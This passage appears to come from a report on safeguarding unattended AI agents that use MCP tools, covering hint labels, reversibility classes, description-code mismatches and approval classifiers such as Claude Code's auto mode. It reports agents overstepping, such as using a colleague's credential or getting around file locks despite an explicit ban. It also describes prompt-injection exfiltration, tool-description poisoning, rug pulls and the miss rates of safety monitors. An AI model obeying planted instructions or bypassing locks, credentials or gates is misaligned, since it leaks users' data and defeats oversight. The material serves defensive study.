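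Support for the hints is uneven. In March 2026, the maintainers wrote that no client let users filter tools by annotation, although the post about Codex describes settings that come close to this. They also found that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults. Even MCP's own example server, which developers consult to learn the protocol, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May, when *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added the rest.

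The maintainers attribute some of this to users wanting different things. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as an obstacle and prefer a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach. Companies often want more labels than the protocol offers. An unattended run needs both a sandbox, because no one is there to answer a prompt, and labels, because the client still has to decide which calls to allow.

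### Converting hints into reversibility classes

For that decision, the client would like to know whether anyone can undo the call. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore includes a procedure for converting hints from a trusted server into their classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible):

1. If the tool is read-only, it is R0.
2. If it can change things and is open-world, it is R4.
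3. If it can change things, is closed-world and is not destructive, it is R1 (restorable).
4. If it can change things, is closed-world and is destructive, it is R3 (hard to recover).

The software fills in missing hints with the protocol's defaults, so a tool with no hints is rated R4. The software does not use the idempotent hint. No combination of hints gives R2 (compensable), because none indicates whether a further action could make up for the call or what that would cost.

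The table applies this procedure to four tools with truthful labels. The last column gives the class that seems right under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria.

| Tool | Honest hints | Class from hints | Class from the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a private file to the recycle bin | Destructive, closed-world | R3 | R1, while the user can restore it |
| Delete a private file permanently | Destructive, closed-world | R3 | R4, unless a copy exists |
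| Refund a customer | Not destructive, open-world | R4 | R2 or R3, depending on what it takes to get the money back |
| Email a customer | Not destructive, open-world | R4 | R4 |

The tools for moving a file to the recycle bin and for deleting it permanently have identical hints, so the client cannot distinguish them. Both are rated R3, so an unattended agent following the suggested policies could use neither. That is right for permanent deletion, but it also stops the agent from tidying a folder in the safest way available. If the bin tool's developer decides that moving a file to the bin isn't destructive, the tool becomes R1 and the agent can use it.

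Small differences in interpretation matter even more for the refund tool. An author who considers the payment service a closed system might mark the tool as closed-world. Because a refund adds a transaction and deletes nothing, the tool would then be R1, and the agent could send refunds all night without asking. The maintainers warn that "external" may mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs.

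A tool's description can include details that the four hints leave out. The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers that create temporary objects, such as shopping baskets, state in the description how long they keep them. A tool's author could likewise write that the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days and that only an administrator can restore them. The model could read this before choosing a tool, but a client that relies only on the hints would not use it.

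### The comparison on 481 tools

Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes they derived from hints with their own draft labels. They could verify comparable hints for 481 of their 536 tools, on 14 servers. This coverage is probably better than usual, because the servers were reference implementations and products from established companies.

| Draft label | R0 from hints | R1 from hints | R3 from hints | R4 from hints | Total |
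|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 280 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 303 |
| R1 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 28 |
| R2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| R3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 39 |
| R4 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 73 | 98 |
| Total | 292 | 18 | 17 | 154 | 481 |

The class based on a tool's hints matched its draft label for 363 tools and differed for 118, or 24.5%. The hints gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. Most of the matches were read-only tools. Among the 178 tools with a draft label above R0, the classes matched for 83, or 47%.

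In 61 of the 118 disagreements, the hints and the draft labels fell on opposite sides of the software's approval threshold at R2. For 41 of these tools, the hints would have required approval and the draft labels would not. For the other 20, the draft labels would have required approval, but the hints would have let the tool run under the client's ordinary rules. The most serious disagreements were over 10 tools that the researchers had labelled irreversible but the hints classed as having no effect.

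This kind of disagreement could arise even when the tool's author is honest. The read-only hint covers changes to the tool's environment, while R4 also covers disclosure to outsiders. A tool that sends a document to another company for translation might change nothing on either side, so its author could reasonably call it read-only, even though it discloses the document to that company.

These figures measure how often the hints and the labels disagree, not how often the hints are wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi's own review moved nearly all the R1 tools to a higher class. If he was right, many of the 19 tools labeled R1 that the hints placed in R3 or R4 did need approval, and the hints were more accurate than the labels for those tools.

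The table also suggests that some hints deserve more weight than others. Of the 292 tools that the hints marked read-only, the researchers had labelled 280 as R0. The read-only hint is therefore a fairly good basis for letting a tool run unattended, although the ten irreversible tools are a serious exception. Allowing closed-world, non-destructive tools as well would add only 18, and 10 of those needed approval under the draft labels. On these figures, a user could reasonably accept the read-only hint from a trusted server after checking the tools that might send data out, but could not reasonably let an agent change things overnight just because a tool is marked non-destructive.

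### Risk from combinations of tools

Even perfect labels can miss a danger that comes from combining tools. Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. By planting instructions in the untrusted content, an attacker can get the agent to read the private data and send it to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers put such instructions in a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through an MCP calendar server and had a separate tool that could run code on the user's computer.

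An agent with only two tools can leak customers' names by putting them in the web addresses it fetches. Neither searching the customer records nor fetching a page changes anything, so the tools' developers honestly mark both as read-only, and the conversion procedure puts both in R0. A page with planted instructions could still trigger the leak, even though every call had an honest label.

The fetching tool is both read-only and open-world, but the procedure stops after checking the read-only hint. Checking the open-world hint first would catch this attack, but it would also require approval for every web search, even when the agent has read nothing private.

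The maintainers give `search_emails` as an example of a tool that is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on what else the agent can use. MCP lets users mix tools from different servers, which makes risky combinations easy to assemble. The author of an email server doesn't know whether the user has also installed a web browser, so the email tool's label can't include this information.

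The client has a list of the tools in the session, but the current hints give it only part of the information it needs. None of them marks private data, so a tool that returns weather records and one that returns passwords can both be labelled read-only and closed-world. Dumbris also criticises the open-world hint for combining two different risks, reading untrusted material and sending data out.

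With better labels, a client could track what has happened in a session. Once the agent had read untrusted content, the client would treat the session as tainted and require approval for any call that could send data out. A stricter version would never let one tainted sequence of calls include all three capabilities. Waghmare and Sufi's software works on a similar principle, but its extra caution starts after the agent has read any data. In their recordings, a rule that required approval only for high-severity actions would have covered 9 of the 29 attacks that the software covered.

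### Proposals for richer labels

By March 2026, contributors had filed five Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) for new annotations or closely related features. The most developed, SEP-1913, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it after their companies ran into gaps while using MCP.

SEP-1913 would label a tool's results as well as the tool itself, which would help with a tool such as `search_emails` that may return a newsletter on one call and a password on the next. As Dumbris describes it, the sensitivity level of a session could rise but never fall, so the client would still have the session marked as sensitive twenty calls after the agent read a password. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, a contributor, kapil8811, has submitted software for trying out the proposal. The software lets servers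 declare whether data is medical, financial or personal, where it comes from and goes, and how severe the outcome of a call could be.

Dumbris also describes three simpler hints that contributors have discussed. `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that handle sensitive data, and `egressHint` would mark those that can send data out. `reversibleHint` would show whether someone can undo the tool's effects, so a client could distinguish moving a file to the recycle bin from deleting it permanently.

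None of these labels is in the current specification. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April 2026 to consider them, with Morrow and Reichel as its facilitators. The group can only make recommendations. Its initial agenda listed four proposals, all still drafts:

| Proposal | Subject |
|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Checks before a call runs |
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity |
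| SEP-1984 | A broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces |
| SEP-2417 | Which models suit a tool |

`reversibleHint` isn't a separate proposal on this list. The July revision adopted no new risk labels for tools, and the group was still asking whether the protocol should have annotations that change from one call to the next.

A yes/no reversibility label on a tool would fix the recycle-bin problem in the simplest case, but whether a user can restore a file may also depend on which drive it was on, how long ago the agent deleted it, and whose account the agent was using. Refunds would remain a problem because "reversible: no" would cover both bounded and unlimited costs. Waghmare and Sufi's records have optional fields for compensation, time limits on undoing a call, and rules that depend on the call's arguments. A server would have to supply similar information before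 a client could choose among all five classes.

MCP already lets servers attach custom fields to a tool, so a company that runs both the client and the server could add a field for its own undo rules and program its client to read it, without waiting for the protocol to change. Clients from other developers would ignore the field. The maintainers encourage authors to try out ideas this way so that a later proposal can draw on actual use.

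### Whether more labels would make a run safer

Hints are easiest to justify when the same organisation controls both the client and the server. An internal server's author can label every tool accurately, and an administrator can write rules such as "no destructive tools without approval" or "no open-world tools after the agent has read private data". The maintainers argue that hints need not be perfect if the client also checks other evidence. For example, a client might accept a read-only label only when the credential it sends to the server lacks permission to write.

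That example also illustrates the case against relying on labels. If the credential is read-only, the agent cannot change anything through that server, regardless of the label. Otherwise, the client has only the author's assurance that the tool will not make changes. Ten more hints from the same author would be no more reliable, and they would give authors more to fill in when many have not filled in the existing four.

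The maintainers largely accept this. They tell client developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual safety guarantees, and they recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who must be certain that a tool cannot send data out. They also suggest leaving a new label out of the protocol unless it is clear what a client would do differently because of it. `reversibleHint` would pass that test, since a client could skip a prompt because of it, but only if the client had good reason to trust the server.

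Labels can still improve decisions that stricter controls leave open. For example, a cleanup agent needs permission to delete files, so it can't use a read-only credential. A sandbox can confine it to one folder, but the agent can still choose between the recycle bin and permanent deletion. An accurate reversibility label would let the client allow moves to the recycle bin and refuse permanent deletion. If the label were wrong, the sandbox would limit the loss to the contents of that folder.

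## Checking a third party's description against the tool

MCP does not check that a tool does what its description states. A developer could describe `delete_file` as moving files to a recycle bin when the code permanently deletes them, and the client would pass that description to the model unchanged. Before letting an agent use third-party tools unattended, a user therefore needs some idea of how often descriptions are wrong and how to find the wrong ones.

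### Four ways a description can fail

- It can be missing. The server gives the tool a name and arguments, but no text or no hints.
- It can be mistaken. The author believes it, but perhaps someone changed the code and forgot the text.
- It can be deliberately false. The author wants the agent to call the tool for something it would otherwise avoid.
- It can go out of date after the user has accepted it, because someone changes the tool, the text or both.

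A client can detect a missing description by itself and assume the tool is dangerous. A mistaken description looks like a correct one, but the tool usually departs from it in the same way every time, so a test before the run has a fair chance of exposing the mistake. A deliberate lie is harder to catch, because the author can make the tool match its description until it is in real use.

An unattended agent is least able to detect a change in a tool's behavior when the tool's description stays the same. Suppose the storage company stops moving deleted files to its recycle bin on a Tuesday. Everything the user checked on Monday was correct, but on Tuesday night the server still sends the same description and success message, so the client can't detect the change. A person at the screen might happen to open the recycle bin after the first deletion and find it empty, but the agent has no reason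 to look.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. They counted a mismatch if a tool's function differed from its description or if it had effects that the description left out. A program first collected each tool's code, including the project's own functions that the tool called, up to three levels deep. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the code and description were consistent and, separately, whether they were inconsistent. A third prompt settled any disagreement between the two answers.

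This method found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), spread over 775 servers (35%). Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare. The researchers checked 400 of the verdicts by hand, half of each kind. Of the 200 tools reported as mismatched, 8 were fine, and of the 200 passed as matching, 5 were mismatched. The method passed about 15,100 tools in total, so at a rate of 5 in 200 it missed nearly 400 mismatches. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the share of mismatches among tools with descriptions from 11.2% to about 13%. This correction is rough because it relies on only five missed mismatches.

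Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools, which is roughly one tool in 40 overall. This category includes data leaks and heavy use of computing resources as well as changes to stored data or settings. Some tools in other categories also made undeclared changes.

The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description of something the code did not do. Often this only wastes the agent's time, but it can also mean a safeguard is missing. One tool for a financial exchange was described as asking the user for explicit approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order directly. An agent working at night might reasonably call such a tool, expecting the order to wait until morning. Another tool was described as converting a PDF file locally, but it uploaded the file to an outside service.

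*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered more servers with a looser comparison. The researchers took 10,240 servers from three marketplaces, used a language model to extract the features found in each server's code and those mentioned in its documentation, and scored how well the two matched. The match was below 80% for 1,393 servers (13.6%), and below 40% for 314 of those. One server's documentation promised read-only access to GitHub, but its code contained a function that changes user information. The documentation of another server, for a brokerage, left out the functions that place and cancel orders. The researchers give cases like these as examples of hidden changes but do not count them.

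The two studies measured different things, so they agree less closely than their figures of 13% and 13.6% suggest. Li and colleagues counted servers, not tools, and ignored features that were documented but missing from the code. They also used each project's README and manifest files, which are written mainly for people, so the brokerage server might still have sent the model a clear description of each order function.

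Smaller errors are more common. Of the 10,831 servers examined in *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), 3,449 gave wrong meanings for arguments and 3,093 lacked descriptions of what their tools return. Passing a wrong argument can do as much damage as calling the wrong tool. If a cleanup tool deletes files newer than a given date but its description says "older", an agent trying to delete old backups will keep them and delete this week's work.

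In Shi and colleagues' data, 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches between descriptions and tools, so one wrong description is a good reason to distrust that server's other tools.

### How many tools carry hints

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers from one large group in the official registry, packages that users install from npm and run on their own machines. Only 195 started and answered. Of their 2,766 tools, 1,626 (58.8%) had no hints. The same program had measured 41.5% without hints on a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers probably overstate coverage. Of the servers that answered, 72 put hints on every tool, 122 put them on none, and no server put them on only some of its tools.

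Hints seem to be more common on hosted servers, which run on the operator's machines. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on such servers and found that the hint fields were widely used. But a filled-in field is weak evidence that the tool's developer thought about the tool, since the software used to build the server may have supplied a default.

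Coverage matters most for tools that can do damage. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from 1,000 repositories in the registry that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step on the server. Another 20% have the hint but no confirmation step. The 70% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 43% to 88%.

Some destructive tools carry hints that describe them as read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues found that about 5% of the destructive tools flagged by their search program had such a hint and no confirmation step. Including the destructive tools that the program had missed raised this to at least 10.6%. Not all of these hints are errors, because the researchers count sending a message or moving money as destructive, which MCP's narrower definition does not.

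### Descriptions that steer the model

An accurate description can also do harm. The model receives every description before it calls any tool, so an attacker who writes one can include instructions for the model, such as how to use a different server's tools. Security researchers reported this in April 2025 as tool poisoning. It is a form of prompt injection in which the instructions arrive with the tool list, so the agent does not have to open a malicious document first.

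Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that the attack can work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool. Blocking calls to that tool therefore doesn't prevent the attack, and the client has to keep the tool's description from reaching the model. In an unattended run, the log might show only ordinary calls to trusted tools, with no sign that another server's text had prompted them. In the tests for *MCPXKIT* (2025), two attacks delivered through tool descriptions succeeded more than 70% of the time.

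Such attacks appear to be rare in the official registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers for overt poisoning and found none. However, the scan recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories, and it would have missed disguised instructions. Still, a user who picks a server from the registry is much more likely to get a careless description than a poisoned one.

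### Tools that change after the user accepts them

In a "rug pull", a server gets the user's consent and then changes what its tools do. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that the research defining this attack included no large-scale measurement. Kraishan has since examined registry records for 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier. Most of those changes were to wording, which may be harmless, but 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their hosted address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

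Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much slower change, with 3.3% of servers rewriting their registry description within 30 days. The findings differ because Bharti followed every server for a month, while Kraishan looked only at servers with several versions, over as much as eleven months.

Neither study observed changes to the tool descriptions, because the registry does not store them. It keeps only one text of up to 100 characters for each server. An author could rewrite every tool on a server, including the descriptions, without the registry recording any change.

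### A procedure for checking a server

A user who wants to let an agent use someone else's server overnight can check it in this order:

1. Establish who wrote the server and who operates it.
2. Read the source code, if it is available.
3. Call the tool on a disposable account and compare the state before and after.
4. Fix the version, and compare the description with the accepted one at every start.
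5. Treat anything still unexplained as irreversible.

This order saves work because a user can reject an anonymous server without reading its code, and can use the code to choose which arguments to test.

A server's writer and operator may be different parties. If a company hosts a server that a volunteer wrote, the volunteer determines what the code does, and the company determines which version runs and with what settings. A company with a reputation to protect is less likely to lie about a tool, but it can still make mistakes. Li and colleagues found that the code fully matched the documentation for 17 of the 41 servers in the marketplaces' "official" category (41%), compared with 52% of all servers. The sample is small, and official servers may have more features to document.

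Popularity is not a much better guide, because a popular server is probably not fraudulent but its documentation is probably incomplete. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, 3.5% had the most severe mismatches and 53% matched fully. Among the 19 servers with more than 10,000 stars, none had the most severe mismatches, but only 4 matched fully.

### Reading the source

Few users will read thousands of lines of code, but a language model can do much of the reading for them, though its accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Shi and colleagues asked only whether a description was consistent with the code, the model found 47% of the real mismatches in their hand-checked sample. When they asked only whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. Asking both ways and settling disagreements found 97%, with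 4% false alarms. Security scanners are a poor substitute. Of the 197 mismatches, a scanner made for agents flagged 50, and Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, flagged 5.

The user of a hosted server often has no code to read. According to Afsar, 49.7% of the servers in the registry were available only as hosted services by August 2026, up from 42.6% in July. Even if the operator publishes the code, the user can't confirm that the server is running that code.

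A model that rates hosted tools from their names and descriptions can miss what the tools actually do. One tool in Shi and colleagues' data is described as a weather forecast, but its code looks up exchange rates. A model given only the description would rate it as a weather tool. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a system proposed risk labels from descriptions alone. Evaluators who saw only the same descriptions mostly found the labels plausible, but agreed less once they had read the source code. Names are also unreliable. Yao and colleagues' program searched for telling verbs, hints and phrases, and it missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that they listed in full. A model would probably do better than fixed rules, but it cannot report an effect that the text leaves out.

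### Testing on a disposable account

Testing a tool shows what it does without relying on anyone's description of it. Unlike a dry run, a test makes real changes, so it needs an account and data that nobody minds losing. The user records the state of both before and after calling the tool, then looks for differences that the third party's description does not explain.

The result of the check depends on which parts of the system's state the user records. Waghmare and Sufi ran six unmodified tools on fresh test data and had to decide in advance what counted as the state of each system. For SQLite, they compared tables and rows but not the layout of the file on disk. After a tool created a table with automatic numbering and the researchers removed that table, an empty internal table remained. Comparing only the user's own tables would not have revealed it. The leftover table is harmless here,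 but a scheduled job or a new access rule could go unnoticed in the same way.

A test also covers only the arguments tried. According to *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), many real tools show their sensitive behaviour only with particular arguments, credentials or existing data. A tool might safely delete a single record but delete every record if given an empty ID. It might treat a paid account differently from a free trial, or do something extra on the last day of the month. A dishonest author can also write code that detects a new, nearly empty account and does nothing harmful there.

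The test should also use the same client and settings as the real run. Some servers ask the user to confirm a destructive call, but the client has to relay the question. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask for confirmation by default. If the client cannot relay the question, 38 of them block the call, 30 run it anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation argument that the model can fill in itself. A user who tests the tool in a desktop program might see the question and conclude that it always appears. A nightly job in another client might then delete data without anyone being asked.

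### Fixing the version and comparing descriptions

If a server runs on the user's own machine, the user can install one exact version and check its digest, a short code that changes if the package's contents change. This keeps the server's own code from changing, but about 3% of the servers in Kraishan's scan also loaded other packages without specifying exact versions. The user then has to install security fixes manually and repeat the checks each time.

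A client cannot pin the version of a hosted server. It can only save the accepted tool list and server address, then compare them with what it receives at the next start. The comparison should cover tool names, descriptions, argument schemas and hints, since a new optional argument can matter as much as a new sentence in the description. If anything differs when nobody is available to check, the client can withhold the tool until someone reviews the change.

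It should compare digests for every server, not only for those that change often. Bharti tested a policy of rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes, and it caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions were later rewritten. Most of those servers had never changed before. Comparing digests takes very little computation and detects every change in the text. It will also raise alarms over spelling corrections, but probably not many. At the rate Bharti measured, someone with ten typical servers would see one of their registry descriptions change about every three months, though tool descriptions may change more often.

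Restoring a saved conversation can undermine the comparison between a tool and its description. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined four client programs that restore earlier context when they restart. A model could pick a tool from the old context after the user had removed the tool's server, and none of the four programs checked that the tool was still on the current list. Starting each scheduled run in a new conversation avoids this problem.

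### Treating the unexplained as irreversible

These checks may leave an effect seen in the test that neither the description nor the code explains, or a question that no evidence answers, such as who can restore a deleted record. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of putting anything unrecognised in R4 (irreversible) also works in these cases.

The rule leads to many approval requests when most tools lack hints. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if clients asked about every tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive. In the 25 applications they studied, the user would have to approve 83% of the harmless tools that the search program had flagged as suspicious, up from 33%. The checks are worthwhile mainly because each answered question removes a tool from this group.

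The rule also fails if the user never thinks of the question. A plausible wrong description leaves nothing that looks unexplained.

### An archive that lasts 30 days

Suppose a company hosts a customer database with a tool called `archive_record`, described as "Archives the record with the given ID". The tool moves the record to an archive, and the company's system deletes it 30 days later. The tool's author marked it as closed-world and non-destructive because the call itself only moves the record. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conversion procedure, the tool is R1 (restorable), so an agent may use it without asking. If the agent archives 200 records a night, the system begins deleting 200 records a night 30 days later.

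| Step | What the user would find |
|---|---|
| Establish who wrote and operates it | A reputable company, so a lie is unlikely; its retention policy may mention the 30 days |
| Read the source | The deletion, if the tool's own code schedules it; nothing, if a separate cleanup job does it or the company keeps its code private |
| Test on a disposable account | The record moves and the user can restore it; a full comparison might show a new field with an expiry date |
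| Compare the description at each start | Nothing, because the text has not changed |
| Treat the unexplained as irreversible | No deletion, but an open question: how long does the archive keep a record? |

The test is the most misleading step here, because restoring the record immediately afterwards works. To see the deletion, the user would have to leave the test record alone for a month, or run a private copy of the server and set its clock forward. Reading the code may not reveal the deletion either. Trofimov and Novikov point out that one step for the agent can be a longer process inside the provider's system. Shi and colleagues' method would miss a separate cleanup job, because it follows only the functions that the tool calls.

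The retention policy and the expiry field are the easiest clues to check, but they help only if the user thinks to ask how long "archived" records are kept. A user who asks and gets no answer should put the tool in R4 and keep it out of the nightly run. A user who learns of the 30-day limit can let the agent archive records if a person reviews the archive at least every few weeks. If the company later cuts the period to seven days without changing the description, the nightly comparison will not detect the change.

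## Deciding each call when nobody can be asked

A user who checks a server beforehand can approve some tools for the night and exclude others, but some calls will still be doubtful. Suppose an agent asked to tidy the shared folder tries at two in the morning to delete `old_reports`, a subfolder of 300 files that nobody has opened for a year. The user never mentioned this subfolder. The client could show a permission prompt during the day, but at night the call has to go through a gate, which is any mechanism that lets a call run, holds it for a person or refuses it.

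### Ways to handle a doubtful call

| Choice | What happens to `old_reports` | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the call | The agent deletes it | The files, if the user wanted them |
| Run it after a capture | The software saves a copy, then the agent deletes the original | Storage and time, and any effects the copy doesn't cover |
| Skip it and go on | It stays, and the agent sorts the other files | Unfinished work, and trouble if later steps needed the deletion |
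| Queue it for the morning | It stays until a person decides | A delay, during which the files may change |
| End the run | It stays, and so does everything else | All the remaining work, perhaps with a job half done |

A capture suits calls that change only private data, such as this deletion. If the software can't save the copy, the call should not run. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the software withheld the edit every time they made the copy unavailable. A capture doesn't help with an email or a payment, because restoring a file can't undo either.

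Skipping a call does little harm if the rest of the work doesn't depend on it. The agent can leave `old_reports` alone and still sort everything else. But if it skips deleting an outdated price list and then emails customers a link to the folder, they may order at the old prices. The same can happen if it queues the deletion instead of skipping it.

Ending the run is the safest response when a call looks like the result of a prompt injection, but it can cause damage. If an agent stops after moving half of a company's customers to a new billing system, some may receive two invoices and others none.

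A gate that runs a held call if nobody objects within, say, ten minutes would approve every call it held while everyone was asleep, even though it held those calls because they were doubtful. Silence might be weak evidence that a colleague at their desk doesn't mind, but a sleeping colleague will be silent whether the call is harmless or disastrous, so their silence is no evidence that the call is safe.

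The default should therefore not depend on an answer. Qoder, another coding agent, has a mode for runs without a screen, in which it refuses any action it would normally ask about. In Claude Code, developers can add their own checks, called hooks, which run before each call. If a hook reports no decision, the call goes through the normal permission process, and Anthropic states that the lack of a decision does not count as approval. Some of the MCP tools that Yao and colleagues examined, however, run anyway if the client can't relay their request for confirmation.

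### How auto mode decides a call

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented gate that works without a person. Anthropic describes a series of checks, and a call that passes an early one never reaches the later ones:

1. Fixed rules come first. The user's own rules can block a tool or require a prompt. Tools that only read or search files run immediately, as do tools that the user has allowed through a narrow rule.
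2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, on the reasoning that the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to MCP tools and changes to files elsewhere. The classifier first acts as a fast filter and gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the call, the classifier takes a second look at the same information and reasons step by step before deciding.

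The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A few actions are exempt, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. Users can change the blocked actions and the exceptions, and name the websites, storage and code repositories they trust. By default, the classifier treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted.

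Under the instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission to make changes. A request to tidy the shared folder would probably not cover deleting `old_reports`.

The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they might contain planted instructions. It also removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic also tested a version that saw only the tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

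With so little information, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, the input now includes the repository's status, which shows whether uncommitted work could be lost. Before a push, it includes whether the destination is public or private.

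Claude Code can also hand part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. To the subagent, the main agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so a task the user never wanted could appear authorised. So the classifier checks the task before the main agent hands it over. It checks the subagent's actions again at the end, in case something the subagent read had misled it, but by then it can only add a warning to the results.

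When auto mode refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in the session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If Claude Code is running from a script with no screen, it ends the process instead. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, any allowed call resets the count of consecutive refusals, and users cannot change either limit.

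Scripted runs still started in Manual mode as of 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so someone setting up such a script has to turn on auto mode.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. This brings the gate to many people who don't write code. The safety data Anthropic published with the announcement covers only Claude Code, and a classifier that does well on shell commands may do worse on emails and calendar changes.

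### Anthropic's error rates

A gate's miss rate is the share of dangerous calls it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless calls it blocks. Anthropic measured both when it introduced auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
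| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but nearly triples the misses. A cautious user might prefer the filter alone for an overnight run because it misses less, but with its false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 refusals after about 235 harmless calls, which would end a scripted run.

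The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misread consent, for example by taking "clean up the PR" to cover a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

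Users can reduce this problem by stating exactly what they consent to. "Delete local branches that I have already merged, and leave the remote ones alone" leaves less to interpret than "clean up old branches". Precision matters more for a scheduled job, because nobody is there to correct a misreading and the same vague prompt may run every night.

### What the rates mean for a year of nights

Suppose an agent runs every night and attempts one dangerous call every 20 nights. That makes about 18 dangerous calls a year. If auto mode misses 17% of them, about three get through:

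365 / 20 × 0.17 ≈ 3.1

At a miss rate in the plausible range of 9% to 30%, roughly two to five of the 18 calls would run, compared with all 18 without a gate. If misses are independent, the chance of a whole year without one would be only about 5%, even with auto mode. The user therefore needs a way to recover from a bad call, however good the gate is.

The figure of one dangerous call every 20 nights is an assumption, and the real rate depends heavily on the work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a language model continue it by playing the user and the tools. They did this with three recent models and three situations that might lead an agent to overstep. Most of the 900 continuations went well, and about seven in ten received the lowest score on a ten-point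 scale of overeagerness.

Agents did what the researchers were testing for in 1% to 94% of runs, depending mainly on the situation. When a server rejected the agent's credential and a colleague's working one was in a nearby file, agents used the colleague's in 1% to 6% of runs. An agent doing routine work overnight may therefore rarely need the gate, while one that keeps running into locked files or rejected passwords may need it often. An explicit ban in the project's instructions completely stopped two of the models from getting around file locks, but Kimi K3 kept doing it.

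False alarms also add up over a long run. At a rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless calls produce about 20 refusals:

5,000 × 0.004 = 20

This is enough to end a scripted run. Because the number of refusals varies by chance, the run would have roughly an even chance of reaching the limit before it finished. In a run of 2,500 calls, the chance would be well under 1%. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 test calls included file reads and other calls that never reach the classifier. If they did, the false-alarm rate among the calls the classifier reviews would be higher.

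Few agents make 5,000 calls in a night. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving company, that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. It would have had to make a call every five seconds to reach 5,000. The limit of three refusals in a row may end more runs. If refusals were independent, three in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.4%, but an agent that needs a blocked action is likely to try two similar ones next.

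### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. The agent works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands without network access. It has to request permission for anything else. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent answers these requests in the user's place. This reviewer also handles calls to MCP tools that need approval because of their annotations or the user's settings. Calls to a tool that its author has wrongly marked as read-only may therefore never reach the reviewer.

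Auto-review checks only actions that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. A user who sets Codex never to ask for approval, which might seem sensible for an overnight run, also turns off the review.

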